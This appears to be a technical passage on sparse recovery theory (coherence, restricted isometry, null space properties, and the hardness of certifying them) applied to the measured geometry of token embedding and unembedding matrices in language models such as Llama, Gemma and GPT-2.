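For columns of length 1, the Gram matrix of a pair has eigenvalues 1 plus and 1 minus their inner product. So δ_2 = μ exactly. For larger k, every eigenvalue of a Gram matrix lies within the largest row sum of its off-diagonal absolute values from 1. Each row has k − 1 such entries, none above μ, and therefore

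δ_k ≤ (k − 1)μ.

The cumulative coherence μ₁(k − 1) gives a tighter bound on the same row sums.

If a 4,096 × 32,000 matrix attained the Welch bound, its coherence μ would be 0.0146. Then δ_2k would be at most (2k − 1) × 0.0146, which stays below 1/√2 up to k = 24. Candès's threshold would lower the limit to k = 14, and another member of Cai and Zhang's family, applied to 40 columns at a time, would raise it to k = 27. All three limits are lower than the k = 34 that follows directly from coherence, because the bound on δ_k allows for a set of columns in which every overlap is as large as possible and has the least favourable sign.

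So restricted isometry adds nothing if μ is all one knows about the matrix. Since μ can't be much below 1/√d when n is several times d, bounding δ_k through μ only works for k up to order √d, whatever threshold one uses. Kasiviswanathan and Rudelson report that most explicit constructions have the same limit, and that the best one they know of exceeds √d only by a factor of a very small power of d. A better result needs a bound on δ_k that accounts for cancellation among many overlaps, and for random matrices one can get such a bound from independence.

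A single large overlap between columns weakens the restricted isometry guarantee more than the coherence guarantee. A k-sparse vector is also (k+1)-sparse, so δ_k never decreases as k grows, and δ_2k ≥ δ_2 = μ. One pair of unit columns with cosine 0.9 therefore violates δ_2k < 1/√2 for every k, including k = 1. The coherence bound still guarantees recovery for k = 1 with such a matrix, and the nearly orthogonal example with one planted pair allowed ℓ1 recovery up to k = 3.

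### Multiplying on the left

Let P be any invertible d × d matrix. Then PAh = 0 exactly when Ah = 0, so A and PA have the same null space. They therefore have the same spark, and without noise ℓ1 minimisation succeeds on the same sparse vectors for both. But P can greatly change the angles between columns.

For the colour vectors, let P shrink the vertical coordinate to a tenth:

| | Red | Green | Blue | μ | δ_2 |
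|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.866) | (−0.5, −0.866) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PA | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.0866) | (−0.5, −0.0866) | 0.985 | 0.994 |

The vectors in the second row lie almost on one line, and δ_2 is far above 1/√2. No overall rescaling of PA brings δ_2 below 0.99. But the three vectors still sum to zero, so the null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1), and ℓ1 minimisation recovers each single colour exactly. RIP is therefore sufficient but not necessary for exact recovery, and a large μ or δ_k in a learned matrix may reflect only that the space is stretched in a few directions.

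This invariance is also useful in proofs. *Learning Trees of ℓ0-Minimization Problems* (2023) shows that a matrix has the RIP after multiplication by a suitable invertible matrix, and concludes that the original has the null space property. Cahill and colleagues prove that this approach doesn't work for every matrix with the null space property. They construct matrices A that satisfy the property comfortably, but for which no invertible P gives PA a δ_2k below the threshold.

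P can harm recovery when there is noise. If noise enters after the multiplication, an error of 0.0866 in the vertical coordinate moves the image of green to the midpoint between green and blue. Before the multiplication, the error would have to be 0.866. Cahill and colleagues prove a noise bound for any matrix that shares its null space with an RIP matrix, but the bound's constant is divided by the smallest positive singular value of the matrix and also grows with √(n/k). High coherence caused by stretching is therefore a bigger problem for recovery when the activations are noisier or the numerical precision is lower.

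The RIP is stronger than necessary even for recovery from noisy measurements. Cahill and colleagues describe a robust version of the null space property that is equivalent to a stable error bound for ℓ1 minimisation, and they cite random matrices that have this property but not the RIP.

A network layer left-multiplies its activations by a weight matrix, which is often far from invertible. Kasiviswanathan and Rudelson prove that a product XR, with X fixed and R random, has the RIP with high probability if the stable rank of X is at least of order k log(n/k). The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so it is close to 1 when a single direction dominates, however many dimensions X has. It is 1.01 for the P in the colour example. The theorem covers random word vectors followed by a fixed linear map, but learned word vectors are not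 random.

### Rescaling the columns

Multiplying each column i by a positive number cᵢ preserves the spark and the uniqueness of sparse solutions, because each coefficient xᵢ becomes xᵢ/cᵢ, which is zero exactly when xᵢ is. It also preserves μ, which depends only on the angles between columns. But it changes the null space by dividing each entry hᵢ of a null vector h by cᵢ, and this can change ℓ1 recovery.

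If the red vector is shortened to (0.4, 0) and the others stay the same, the solver can produce y = (1, 0) with 2.5 units of red, or with −1 of green and −1 of blue. The absolute values in the second option sum to only 2, so ℓ1 minimisation chooses it and fails to recover a signal made only of red, although no angle has changed. This failure begins once red is shorter than half the length of the others. Weighting each coefficient by its column's length, as Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad do, removes the problem.

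| Operation on A | Spark and uniqueness | Exact ℓ1 recovery | μ | δ_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply on the left by an invertible matrix | Unchanged | Unchanged | Can change | Can change |
| Rescale columns by different amounts | Unchanged | Can change | Unchanged | Can change |
| Multiply the whole matrix by a constant | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Can change |

Yi and Tan (2015) prove in *Invariance of the spark, NSP order and RIP order under elementary transformations* that column scaling preserves the "order" of both the null space property and the RIP. This only appears to contradict the table. Their definitions allow any finite constant, so having either property of order k amounts to having every k columns linearly independent, which column scaling preserves. The thresholds that guarantee ℓ1 recovery are stricter, and a matrix that meets them may no longer do so after scaling.

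Learned matrices often have columns of very different lengths, so a reported δ_k is hard to interpret without the scaling used. Normalising the columns first makes δ_2 equal to μ, but the resulting constants then apply to a solver that weights each coefficient by the length of its column.

### How far the thresholds fall short

For large Gaussian matrices, Blanchard and colleagues compared how many dimensions d different proof methods require to guarantee that ℓ1 minimisation recovers every k-sparse vector. In the most favourable case for each method, the RIP analysis required d ≥ 317k. Rudelson and Vershynin's argument, based directly on the null space of a random matrix, required 56k, and Donoho's analysis, based on counting the faces of a polytope after a random projection, required 5.9k.

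Poor estimates of δ_k explain little of this. Blanchard and colleagues searched for bad supports in matrices with 200 and 400 rows, and found that their upper bounds on the constants were at most 1.83 times the largest values found by the search. Replacing the bounds with those values would have extended the guaranteed range of k by a factor of 2.5 at most. But their comparison predates Cai and Zhang's theorem and uses an older recovery condition. With the 1/√2 threshold and the best overall rescaling, the same bounds give about 80k instead of 317k, which is still more than 13 times Donoho's figure.

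At the proportions of the 4,096 × 32,000 example, Rudelson and Vershynin's condition allows k of about 55 in the large-matrix limit, compared with 13 from the RIP calculation. Both figures apply to every support at once. Donoho and Tanner also analysed recovery of all but a small fraction of supports. ℓ1 minimisation achieves this at larger k, and the result is closer to what people see when they test the method on random sparse vectors.

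Blanchard and colleagues still see reasons to use the RIP. It works for many kinds of matrix and many decoders, including greedy ones, and the same argument covers noise and approximate sparsity. The polytope results they compare it with are specific to ℓ1 minimisation. But a Gaussian matrix can miss the RIP threshold at a given k and still allow exact recovery at several times that k. For a learned matrix, too, missing the threshold is no evidence that recovery fails.

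## How hard it is to certify a given matrix

Computing μ for a matrix with 4,096 rows and 32,000 columns takes 512 million inner products, which one graphics card can do in seconds. Computing δ_10 from its definition takes far longer, because there are about 3 × 10³⁸ sets of ten columns and each has its own Gram matrix. A machine that handled a trillion sets per second would need about 10¹⁹ years. Even if the result showed that δ_10 < 1/√2, this would guarantee ℓ1 recovery only for k = 5, which coherence already guarantees for a matrix of this size with random columns.

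Enumeration is the obvious method, but there might be a faster one. The hardness theorems are about certifying the RIP, which means proving an upper bound on δ_k that holds for every set of k columns. A single set that violates the bound is enough to refute it, and checking a proposed set is quick.

### Worst-case hardness

Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012) prove in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property* that computing the spark, the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of columns, is NP-hard. Their proof turns any graph into a matrix whose spark determines whether the graph contains a clique of a given size. They deduce that computing δ_k and the null space constant is also NP-hard. The null space constant is the largest share of ‖h‖₁ that k entries can hold for any non-zero h in the null space, and the null space property requires it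 to be below 1/2.

*Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* (Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues, 2012) shows that a fast test for the RIP would also give a fast way to solve the spark problem, which was already known to be NP-hard. That problem is to decide whether some k columns of an integer matrix B are linearly dependent, where B has d rows and n columns and no entry exceeds P in absolute value.

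1. Divide B by a number C that is at least P√(dn), and call the result A. Then A never lengthens any vector, so the upper half of the RIP holds automatically.
2. If some k columns of B are dependent, A sends a k-sparse vector to zero, and the RIP fails for every δ below 1.
3. If no k columns are dependent, the Gram matrix of any k columns of B has a positive determinant. Its entries are integers, so the determinant is at least 1. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, and none of them exceeds kdP², so the smallest is at least 1/(kdP²)^(k−1).
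4. Dividing that number by C² gives some ε > 0, and A has the RIP with δ = 1 − ε.

So A has the RIP for this δ exactly when no k columns of B are dependent.

The reduction's weak point is that ε is tiny, about 10⁻⁵⁰ for a 4,096 × 32,000 matrix with entries −1, 0 and 1, and k = 10. The reduction therefore shows that it is hard to tell whether δ_k is below 1 − 10⁻⁵⁰, while the recovery theorems require it to be below about 0.7. Tillmann and Pfetsch point out the same limitation in their own proof. They also prove that it is hard to decide whether the null space constant is below 1, but leave open the case of 1/2, which is the one that matters for recovery.

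*Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (Weed, 2017) removed the limitation for the RIP. For every δ between 0 and 1, there are constants λ₁ and λ₂ above 1 such that it is NP-hard to distinguish matrices that have the RIP at k and δ from matrices that fail it even at the weaker settings k/λ₁ and λ₂δ. This is true even if the upper inequality is known to hold. So unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can approximate δ_k to within a factor arbitrarily close to 1. But the theorem gives no values for the constants, so it doesn't rule out an efficient method that is always right to within, say, a factor of two. *Computational Complexity of Certifying Restricted Isometry Property* (2014) had already reached a similar conclusion from a less secure assumption, the small-set expansion hypothesis, and left open whether certification stays hard for matrices that also have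 some natural property, such as low coherence.

### Random matrices

Worst-case theorems might depend on contrived matrices, so Wang, Berthet and Plan (2016), in *Average-case hardness of RIP certification*, study typical random ones. They define a certifier as a test that never accepts a matrix without the RIP and accepts at least two thirds of random matrices. A test based on coherence is such a certifier once d exceeds a constant times k² log(n)/δ². Random matrices already have the RIP at a much smaller d, of order k log(n)/δ².

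Wang and colleagues give evidence that no efficient certifier closes this gap. They assume that no polynomial-time test can detect an unusually dense group of vertices planted in a random graph when the group is somewhat smaller than the square root of the number of vertices. Under that assumption, for any α below 1, no polynomial-time certifier works throughout the range where d exceeds k^(1+α) log(n)/δ². However, in all their hard cases, δ shrinks to zero as the matrix grows, while sparse recovery only needs a fixed δ.

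Ding, Kunisky and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property* that certification takes time of about n^(k²/d), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Their argument covers every fixed δ between 0 and 1, and k from well above √d up to order d/log n. They compare a purely random matrix, which has the RIP, with one that lacks it because a sparse vector has been planted almost in its null space. A certifier would be able to tell the two apart, but they prove that no low-degree polynomial in the entries can. Extending this result to all algorithms requires the low-degree conjecture, that such polynomials do about as well as any algorithm of comparable running time on natural problems of this type.

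An algorithm by Koiran and Zouzias already achieves this running time, by examining all sets of some smaller size r. One can see why smaller sets help from an inequality for columns of unit length:

δ_k ≤ (k − 1)/(r − 1) × δ_r, for r between 2 and k.

The inequality holds because every pair of columns in a set of k appears in the same number of its subsets of size r, so averaging over those subsets bounds the whole set. With r = 2, it gives the familiar bound (k − 1)μ. For random columns, δ_r grows like √(r log(n)/d), and substituting this into the inequality shows that r must be of order k² log(n)/d.

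Checking triples of columns instead of pairs gains little at the size of a language model's token matrix. For random columns with d = 4,096 and n = 32,000, checking pairs proves that δ_k is below 1/√2 for sets of up to 8 columns. Checking all 5.5 trillion triples would raise this to about 11, which still covers only k = 5 because the recovery condition is on δ_2k. The asymptotic theorems are also of little use at this size. The earlier probability calculation showed that these random matrices satisfy the recovery condition, after rescaling, for sets of up to 26 columns, which is below √d = 64, where the hard range of Ding and colleagues begins.

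### What the hardness results leave open

NP-hardness concerns algorithms that must be right on every input, so many matrices may still be easy to certify. Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues make this point, giving the example of matrices whose coherence is low enough to prove the RIP. The average-case theorems don't apply directly to a trained matrix either, because its entries are far from independent Gaussians. A trained matrix might have structure that makes a proof easy, or it might have two nearly parallel columns, which violate the RIP and can be found in seconds. Tillmann and Pfetsch also note that for any fixed k the running time is polynomial in n, but a running time of n^10 is still hopeless in practice.

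However, the average-case results suggest that a failed search for bad sets of columns in a trained matrix is only weak evidence that there are none. The planted matrices of Ding and colleagues contain such a set, and if the conjecture is right, no fast algorithm can detect it.

### Methods that bound δ_k from above

Coherence and the Babel function give upper bounds on δ_k through row sums. Because of the Welch bound, these bounds can't establish δ_k < 1/√2 for sets of more than 49 columns of any 4,096 × 32,000 matrix with unit-norm columns.

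Semidefinite relaxation gives an upper bound on δ_k, the largest absolute value of xᵀ(AᵀA − I)x over k-sparse unit vectors x. Let Z be the matrix of products xᵢxⱼ. Z is positive semidefinite, its diagonal sums to 1, and the absolute values of its entries sum to at most k. The relaxation maximises over every matrix with those properties, including some that no k-sparse vector produces, so the result is at least δ_k. The problem is convex, but if A has 32,000 columns, Z has about a billion entries, far more than general-purpose solvers can handle.

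Linear programming can bound the null space constant instead. For each position i, the program maximises hᵢ subject to Ah = 0 and ‖h‖₁ ≤ 1. If the largest answer over all n positions is α, no k entries of a null space vector can hold more than a share kα of its ℓ1 norm, so ℓ1 recovery works whenever kα < 1/2. Multiplying A on the left by an invertible matrix doesn't change α, which is an advantage over every bound on δ_k. By linear programming duality, α is also the worst error that the best linear probes make on vectors with a single entry equal to 1. For the three colour vectors, α is 1/3.

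This second reading of α shows why the test can't certify larger k. The n × n table of probe responses has rank at most d, so it can't be very close to the identity matrix. For a 4,096 × 32,000 matrix, some entry must differ from the corresponding identity entry by at least 0.0143, which limits the test to k = 34, the same limit as for coherence. Wang and colleagues report the same problem for every relaxation proposed before their paper, none of which can guarantee good recovery when n is at least 2d unless d is of order k².

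### Explicit constructions and the √d barrier

One way to avoid certification is to construct a matrix together with a proof that it has the RIP. Proofs that rely on row sums stop at k of order √d here too. In 2011 Bourgain and four co-authors got past √d by showing that overlaps of different signs or phases partly cancel. They first raised the exponent of d to 1/2 + 5.5 × 10⁻²⁸, and by 2022 the record was 1/2 + 8.15 × 10⁻⁸, according to Kümmerle and Mixon (2026), *Explicit restricted isometries with k = m^(2/3−o(1))*. At d = 4,096, the 2022 record improves on √d by less than one part in a million. Gamarnik showed in 2018 that for matrices with vastly more columns, where d is only of order (log n)², an explicit construction with k of order √d would also yield explicit Ramsey graphs that combinatorialists had been seeking for decades.

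Kümmerle and Mixon raise the exponent to 2/3. They state that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved the main theorem in one attempt, and they have since had the paper's theorems checked in the proof assistant Lean. The overlaps between their matrix's columns take two absolute values, one of order d^(−1/3) and the other of order d^(−2/3). At d = 4,096 these would be around 1/16 and 1/256, compared with about 1/64 for the Welch bound, so the matrix does not have low coherence. The proof uses row sums to bound the contribution of the small overlaps. It then shows that no small set of columns contains many of the large ones, which limits their combined contribution too. Minimising μ is therefore not the only way to get a small δ_k, and may not be the best one.

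The proof uses only the absolute values of the cosines. Many people thought such proofs could not work for sets of more than about √d columns, but Kümmerle and Mixon show that the true limit on the exponent of d is 2/3. For a matrix with d = 4,096 and n = 32,000, their inequality implies that no argument from absolute cosines can prove δ_k < 1/√2 for sets of more than 186 columns.

In principle, one could apply the same two-part bound to a learned matrix, but one would have to show that no small set of columns contains too many large overlaps. Kümmerle and Mixon derive this from a theorem in geometry about their particular vectors. No such theorem exists for a learned matrix, so one would have to rule out dense groups in a graph, the kind of problem that Wang and colleagues assume is hard.

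### Methods that bound δ_k from below

The simplest way to get a lower bound on δ_k is to sample sets of k columns at random and compute the eigenvalues of their Gram matrices. The constant is at least as large as the largest deviation from 1 observed. Sampling cannot give an upper bound unless it covers every set. If a million random sets of ten columns all satisfy a proposed bound, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in a million of all such sets violate it, but that could still be about 10³³ of the 3 × 10³⁸ possible sets.

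Random sampling can also easily miss bad sets that depend on a few particular columns. If the matrix has one pair with cosine 0.9, a random set of ten contains that pair about once in 11 million draws. Sampling underestimates the worst deviation even for purely random columns. At this size, the eigenvalues of a typical set of ten lie within about 0.1 of 1, but a rough calculation gives a deviation of about 0.3 for the worst set.

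(Sampling does answer a different question well. If the supports come from the feature combinations that a network actually meets, the passes show that the matrix is well behaved on most of those.)

A deliberate search finds worse sets of columns than random sampling does. *From Reverse Detection–Estimation Gaps to Computational Lower Bounds for Norm Approximation* (2026) notes that δ_k is a sparse spectral norm of AᵀA − I. Methods from sparse principal component analysis, which looks for a direction of high variance that involves only a few variables, therefore apply here too. A greedy search starts from the worst pair and keeps adding the column that pushes an eigenvalue furthest from 1. Another method multiplies a vector repeatedly by AᵀA − I and after each step sets all but its k largest entries to zero. Both can get stuck before reaching the worst set, but any set they find gives a valid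 lower bound on δ_k.

Sometimes a matrix can be shown to fail without a search over supports. If A has unit columns and x is a k-sparse unit vector with equal non-zero entries, the average of ‖Ax‖² over all supports is 1 + (k − 1)c, where c is the mean signed cosine over all pairs of columns. At least one support reaches this average, so δ_k ≥ (k − 1)c. A mean cosine of 0.03 gives δ_26 ≥ 0.75. This type of failure usually comes from a direction that all the columns share, and multiplying A on the left by a matrix that shrinks that direction may remove the failure without affecting exact recovery.

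| Method | What it gives | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence or Babel function | Upper bound on δ_k | k of order √d |
| All sets of a smaller size r | Upper bound on δ_k | Cost grows like n^r |
| Semidefinite relaxation | Upper bound on δ_k | k of order √d; n² unknowns |
| Linear programs on the null space | Upper bound on the null space constant | k of order √d |
| Random supports | Lower bound on δ_k | Misses rare bad sets |
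| Greedy or sparse-PCA search | Lower bound on δ_k | May miss the worst set |
| Mean cosine | Lower bound on δ_k | Detects only a shared direction |

A large lower bound on a matrix's restricted isometry constant shows that the matrix does not satisfy the RIP, but ℓ1 minimisation may still recover every k-sparse vector. Refuting that requires a k-sparse vector that ℓ1 minimisation fails to recover.

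### Why training voids the random guarantee

Anyone who draws a Gaussian matrix can rely on probability instead of certifying it. If 99 per cent of such matrices have the RIP, then this one very likely does. Although networks usually start from random weights, this probability does not carry over to the trained matrix, because training changes the weights in a way that depends on the data and on the initial draw. Training could produce one of the rare matrices without the RIP every time.

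The guarantee survives small changes. Let A₀ be the initial matrix and A₀ + D the trained one. The length of (A₀ + D)x differs from the length of A₀x by at most ‖Dx‖. If no column moves by more than t, then ‖Dx‖ is at most t√k for a k-sparse unit vector x, and it can reach t√k when the columns move in the same direction. For the random matrix discussed above and sets of 26 columns, moving each column by about a tenth of its length could be enough to make a set linearly dependent. Much larger movements would be harmless if they were independent of one another and of A₀, but training moves related columns together. Anyone who has saved the initial weights can measure these movements.

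Kasiviswanathan and Rudelson's theorem is closer to the situation in a network because only one of its two factors has to be random. It applies to a product XR, where R is random and X is fixed with a high enough stable rank. The reason for the stable rank requirement is easiest to see when R is Gaussian. For a fixed unit vector x, the entries of Rx are independent Gaussians, so ‖XRx‖² is a sum of squares of independent Gaussians, weighted by the squared singular values of X. Relative to its mean, this sum has a standard deviation of at most √(2/s), where s is the stable rank. If all the singular values are equal, s is the number of dimensions and the result is the ordinary one for random matrices. If a few dominate, the sum effectively has fewer terms and varies more. A map with 4,096 outputs and a stable rank of 400 therefore supports roughly a tenth of the sparsity that it would if its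 singular values were equal.

A network with random, untrained token vectors would fit the theorem if its later weights had been chosen independently of those vectors. Full training adjusts the token vectors, so R is no longer random, and adjusts the later weights in response to them, so X is no longer independent of R. The theorem then doesn't apply, even if the trained weights have a high stable rank.

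Freezing the token vectors at their random values and training only the later weights keeps R random, but the trained map X still depends on R. Part of the guarantee still holds if X sends no non-zero vector to zero, because multiplying R by X then leaves noiseless ℓ1 recovery unchanged, regardless of how X was trained.

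## Measured overlaps in embedding and unembedding matrices

Theorems about random matrices don't cover trained ones, but the overlaps in a trained matrix can be measured directly. This is easy for embedding and unembedding matrices, because many language models have public weights and a graphics card can quickly compute all the pairwise cosines. In most of the models studied, the great majority of token pairs are nearly orthogonal. But many tokens have a few close neighbours, and the coherence guarantee depends on the closest pair.

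### Why training makes columns overlap

Some overlaps reflect spelling. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, looked up the nearest neighbour of each token's input embedding and found clusters of variants such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", typically with ten or more tokens sharing the same central token as their nearest neighbour. Words with related meanings, such as "cat" and "dog", also overlap, but less. Guha speculates that the embeddings of such words lean towards a shared direction for something like "animal" rather than directly towards each other.

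In the unembedding matrix, the vectors of two tokens overlap when the tokens can follow the same text. Both "cats" and "dogs" can follow "I like", so the final vector h at that point must give both a high score, and training moves their unembedding vectors closer together. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) therefore treats the cosine between two unembedding vectors as a measure of how interchangeable the tokens are in context.

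Other overlaps come from a lack of training. Developers usually build a model's vocabulary before training, often from different text, so some tokens, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-2's vocabulary, hardly ever occur in the training data. Each training step lowers the scores of tokens that were not the correct next one by pushing their output vectors away from h. Tokens that are never correct receive only these pushes, so Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, expected their output vectors to point in a similar direction. To find such tokens, they averaged the output vectors of tokens known to be unused and ranked all the others by cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) from that average.

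Land and Bartolo found a separate cluster of tokens at a distance near zero in most of the models they examined. Two vectors that are each within 0.05 of the average must have a cosine of at least 0.80 with each other, so two such vectors are enough to raise μ to at least 0.80. Land and Bartolo then prompted each model to repeat the suspicious tokens and counted those to which it never gave a probability above 1 per cent. They confirmed 20 tokens in Llama 2 7B, 556 in Llama 3 8B and 3,161 in Gemma 2B. The confirmed tokens usually made up between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the vocabulary. If all 3,161 output vectors in Gemma 2B share a direction, they form about five million nearly parallel pairs.

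If the input matrix is separate from the output matrix, a token that never appears in the training text never has its input vector used. Only weight decay can change that vector, and it shrinks the vector without turning it. These vectors therefore keep their random initial directions and should overlap no more than random vectors do. Land and Bartolo detect them by their short length instead. In a model with tied embeddings, which uses one matrix for both input and output, the output updates apply to the shared vectors and make them cluster.

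### A direction shared by every column

The remaining cause affects all tokens at once. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) reports a positive average cosine between input embeddings in each of 13 older models, including 0.02 in RoBERTa-base, 0.27 in GPT-2 small, 0.44 in BERT-base-uncased and 0.53 in DistilBERT. If the average cosine is c, the mean of the columns, scaled to unit length, has length about √c, so they all lean towards one direction. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) measures this lean directly in an unembedding matrix, where the vectors have an average cosine of 0.518 with their mean. This corresponds to an average pairwise cosine of about 0.27.

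A shared direction raises the restricted isometry constants, since a mean cosine of c means δ_k is at least (k − 1)c. If c is 0.1, δ_11 is at least 1, and δ_9 is above the 1/√2 threshold. For GPT-2 small, the bound gives δ_4 ≥ 0.81, so the condition for recovering 2-sparse vectors fails.

Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant helps only when k is small. The bound comes from a set of k columns whose Gram matrix has a largest eigenvalue of at least 1 + (k − 1)c. The eigenvalues sum to k, so the smallest is at most 1 − c. Once the ratio of the largest to the smallest exceeds 5.83, no constant can bring both within 1/√2 of 1. For c = 0.1, this happens at 44 columns.

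Shrinking the shared direction can remove these failures without affecting exact recovery. Unlike shrinking, subtracting the mean vector m from every column is not a left multiplication. The centred matrix maps a vector h to Ah − m(h₁ + … + hₙ), so a vector in the null space of A is generally not in the null space of the centred matrix unless its entries sum to zero. Shrinking or whitening is therefore the appropriate correction for sparse recovery, because centring the columns generally changes the recovery problem.

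For an unembedding matrix, centring is exactly right. Token i has the score ⟨uᵢ, h⟩, where uᵢ is its output vector. Adding a vector v to every uᵢ changes every score by the same amount:

⟨uᵢ + v, h⟩ = ⟨uᵢ, h⟩ + ⟨v, h⟩.

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Adding ⟨v, h⟩ to every score multiplies both the numerator and the total by e^⟨v, h⟩, which cancels. The probabilities therefore stay the same for every input, but the cosines between the output vectors can change greatly. If the output vectors are nearly orthogonal and have length 1, adding a vector of length 3 in a direction nearly orthogonal to all of them raises every pairwise cosine to about 0.9. Two models with identical outputs can therefore have unembedding matrices with very different values of μ.

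This freedom also helps explain where the shared direction comes from. Adding the same vector to every output vector doesn't change the loss, so the gradients of the output vectors must sum to zero. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) shows that plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with or without momentum, therefore never moves the mean output vector. The mean drifts only if the optimiser rescales the gradients unevenly, as the widely used Adam does. The size of the mean can thus depend on the optimiser, even though it doesn't affect the model's predictions.

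*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses the same fact in training, subtracting the mean output embedding after each step to keep the scores from growing too large. For an existing model with separate matrices, one can subtract the mean once before measuring the cosines. This should happen before scaling the vectors to unit length, because scaling them first changes the differences between them, which determine which token scores higher. In a tied model, subtracting the mean would also change the input embeddings, so one has to use a separate copy of the matrix.

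### One number for 45 models

Guha's main measurement covers the input embeddings of 45 open models. For each model, Guha defines ε as the mean of all pairwise cosines plus two standard deviations. This treats pairs of unrelated tokens as the bulk of the distribution and pairs of related tokens as its right tail, so the boundary between them indicates how large accidental overlaps can get. Guha describes the two-standard-deviation cutoff as a heuristic.

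Of the 45 models, 14 have ε above 0.2 and the other 31 have ε below 0.1. The table lists a selection, together with the value for random vectors in the same number of dimensions, d. Cosines between random vectors have mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, so their ε is 2/√d.

| Model | d | Guha's ε | ε for random vectors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 3,072 | 0.999 | 0.036 | 27.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 0.398 | 0.033 | 11.9 |
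| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 896 | 0.360 | 0.067 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 0.282 | 0.044 | 6.4 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 2,880 | 0.230 | 0.037 | 6.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 0.074 | 0.027 | 2.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 0.031 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 3.1 |
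| Phi 2 | 2,560 | 0.055 | 0.040 | 1.4 |

Nearly all the models in the high group have tied embeddings. Guha suggests that a single matrix can't easily serve as both the embedding and the unembedding and stay nearly orthogonal. A more specific explanation is the drift of the output vectors, since tying would carry their shared mean into the input embeddings. Consistent with this, Guha reports average cosines between 0.1 and 0.9 for most of the high group, and finds that the cosines in tied matrices are distributed like those in separate unembedding matrices. Neither explanation accounts for every model, because some Gemma models are tied and have a low ε, and some models with separate matrices have a high one.

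A large average overlap doesn't rule out superposition, because a shared mean takes up only one dimension. Guha argues the opposite, concluding that the embeddings in the high group do not use superposition because vectors with a large average overlap can't serve as distinguishable directions. GPT-2 small isn't among the 45, but from Luisto's figures its ε would be 0.38, well inside the high group. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLaCO*, analyse a model in which every unit column has the same share of one common direction. Under that model, removing the common direction and rescaling the columns would bring GPT-2's ε down to about 0.15. That is twice the random value of 0.07, about the same ratio as for Llama 2 7B, which is in the low group.

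Gemma 7B's columns are almost parallel by Guha's measure, but the differences between them can still be used to find under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo confirmed 800 such tokens using plain cosine distances. They found 802 after centring the matrix and 797 after removing its main direction instead.

In models with separate matrices, Guha also compared each token's input vector with its output vector and found them largely orthogonal. Measuring one matrix therefore can't substitute for measuring the other. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) supports this by computing the cosines among the same 20,000 tokens in different models and checking whether the same tokens are close in each. Across three Llama 3 models with separate matrices, the patterns of closeness were very similar in the unembeddings but not in the embeddings. This result would be expected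 if the output overlaps mostly reflect the language and many of the small input overlaps are left over from random initialisation.

### Do trained vectors pack better than random ones?

Many token pairs exceed Guha's ε, whereas μ is the maximum over all pairs. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens, which form 512 million pairs. If the cosines were normally distributed, 2.3 per cent of them, or about 12 million, would lie above the mean plus two standard deviations.

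The difference matters for Guha's claim that training packs directions far more tightly than chance. The argument starts from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about random projections, which implies that about exp(dε²/C) vectors can have every pairwise cosine within ε, for some constant C. With ε = 0.0645, d = 4,096 and the theoretical value C = 8, this gives 8 vectors. For each set size, Guha then generated 1,000 random sets of vectors, kept the one with the smallest maximum pairwise cosine, and fitted C to the results. The fitted value, about 3.03, raises the count to 277. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens, so its training appears to have produced a much better arrangement.

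But C was fitted to the largest overlap in each random set, and 0.0645 isn't the largest overlap in Llama 2 7B. When both are measured the same way, the result reverses, and random vectors have an ε of 0.031, half that of Llama 2 7B. Only about 9,000 of their 512 million pairs would have a cosine above 0.0645, compared with roughly 12 million in the trained matrix. All 45 models have a higher ε than random vectors of the same dimension. Phi 2 is the closest, at 1.4 times the random value.

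Guha also ran an optimiser directly on sets of vectors, minimising the sum of their overlaps raised to a power between 40 and 60, so that the largest overlaps dominated. The results fit the formula

ε = √(C ln(n/d)/d), with C about 1.29,

where ε is now a true maximum. For d = 4,096 and n = 32,000 the formula gives 0.025. Random vectors of this size have a maximum of about 0.094, so direct optimisation improves greatly on chance, and the coherence guarantee rises from k = 5 to k = 20. (Columns from orthonormal bases do better still.) This is useful evidence about what is possible, but language models don't train on that objective. Guha's estimate that Llama 2 7B has room for 40 million directions comes from a version of this formula with 0.0645 as the maximum, a limit that the model's own tokens break millions of times.

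Random vectors tend to have a smaller ε in higher dimensions, because their cosines shrink as 1/√d. Guha notes the same trend among the low-ε models and suggests that larger models may favour stability over capacity. In the Llama 3.1 family, however, the ratio of ε to its random value rises with model size, from 1.8 to 2.0 to 3.1. The models also aren't independent samples. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3.2, for example, have the same ε to five decimal places.

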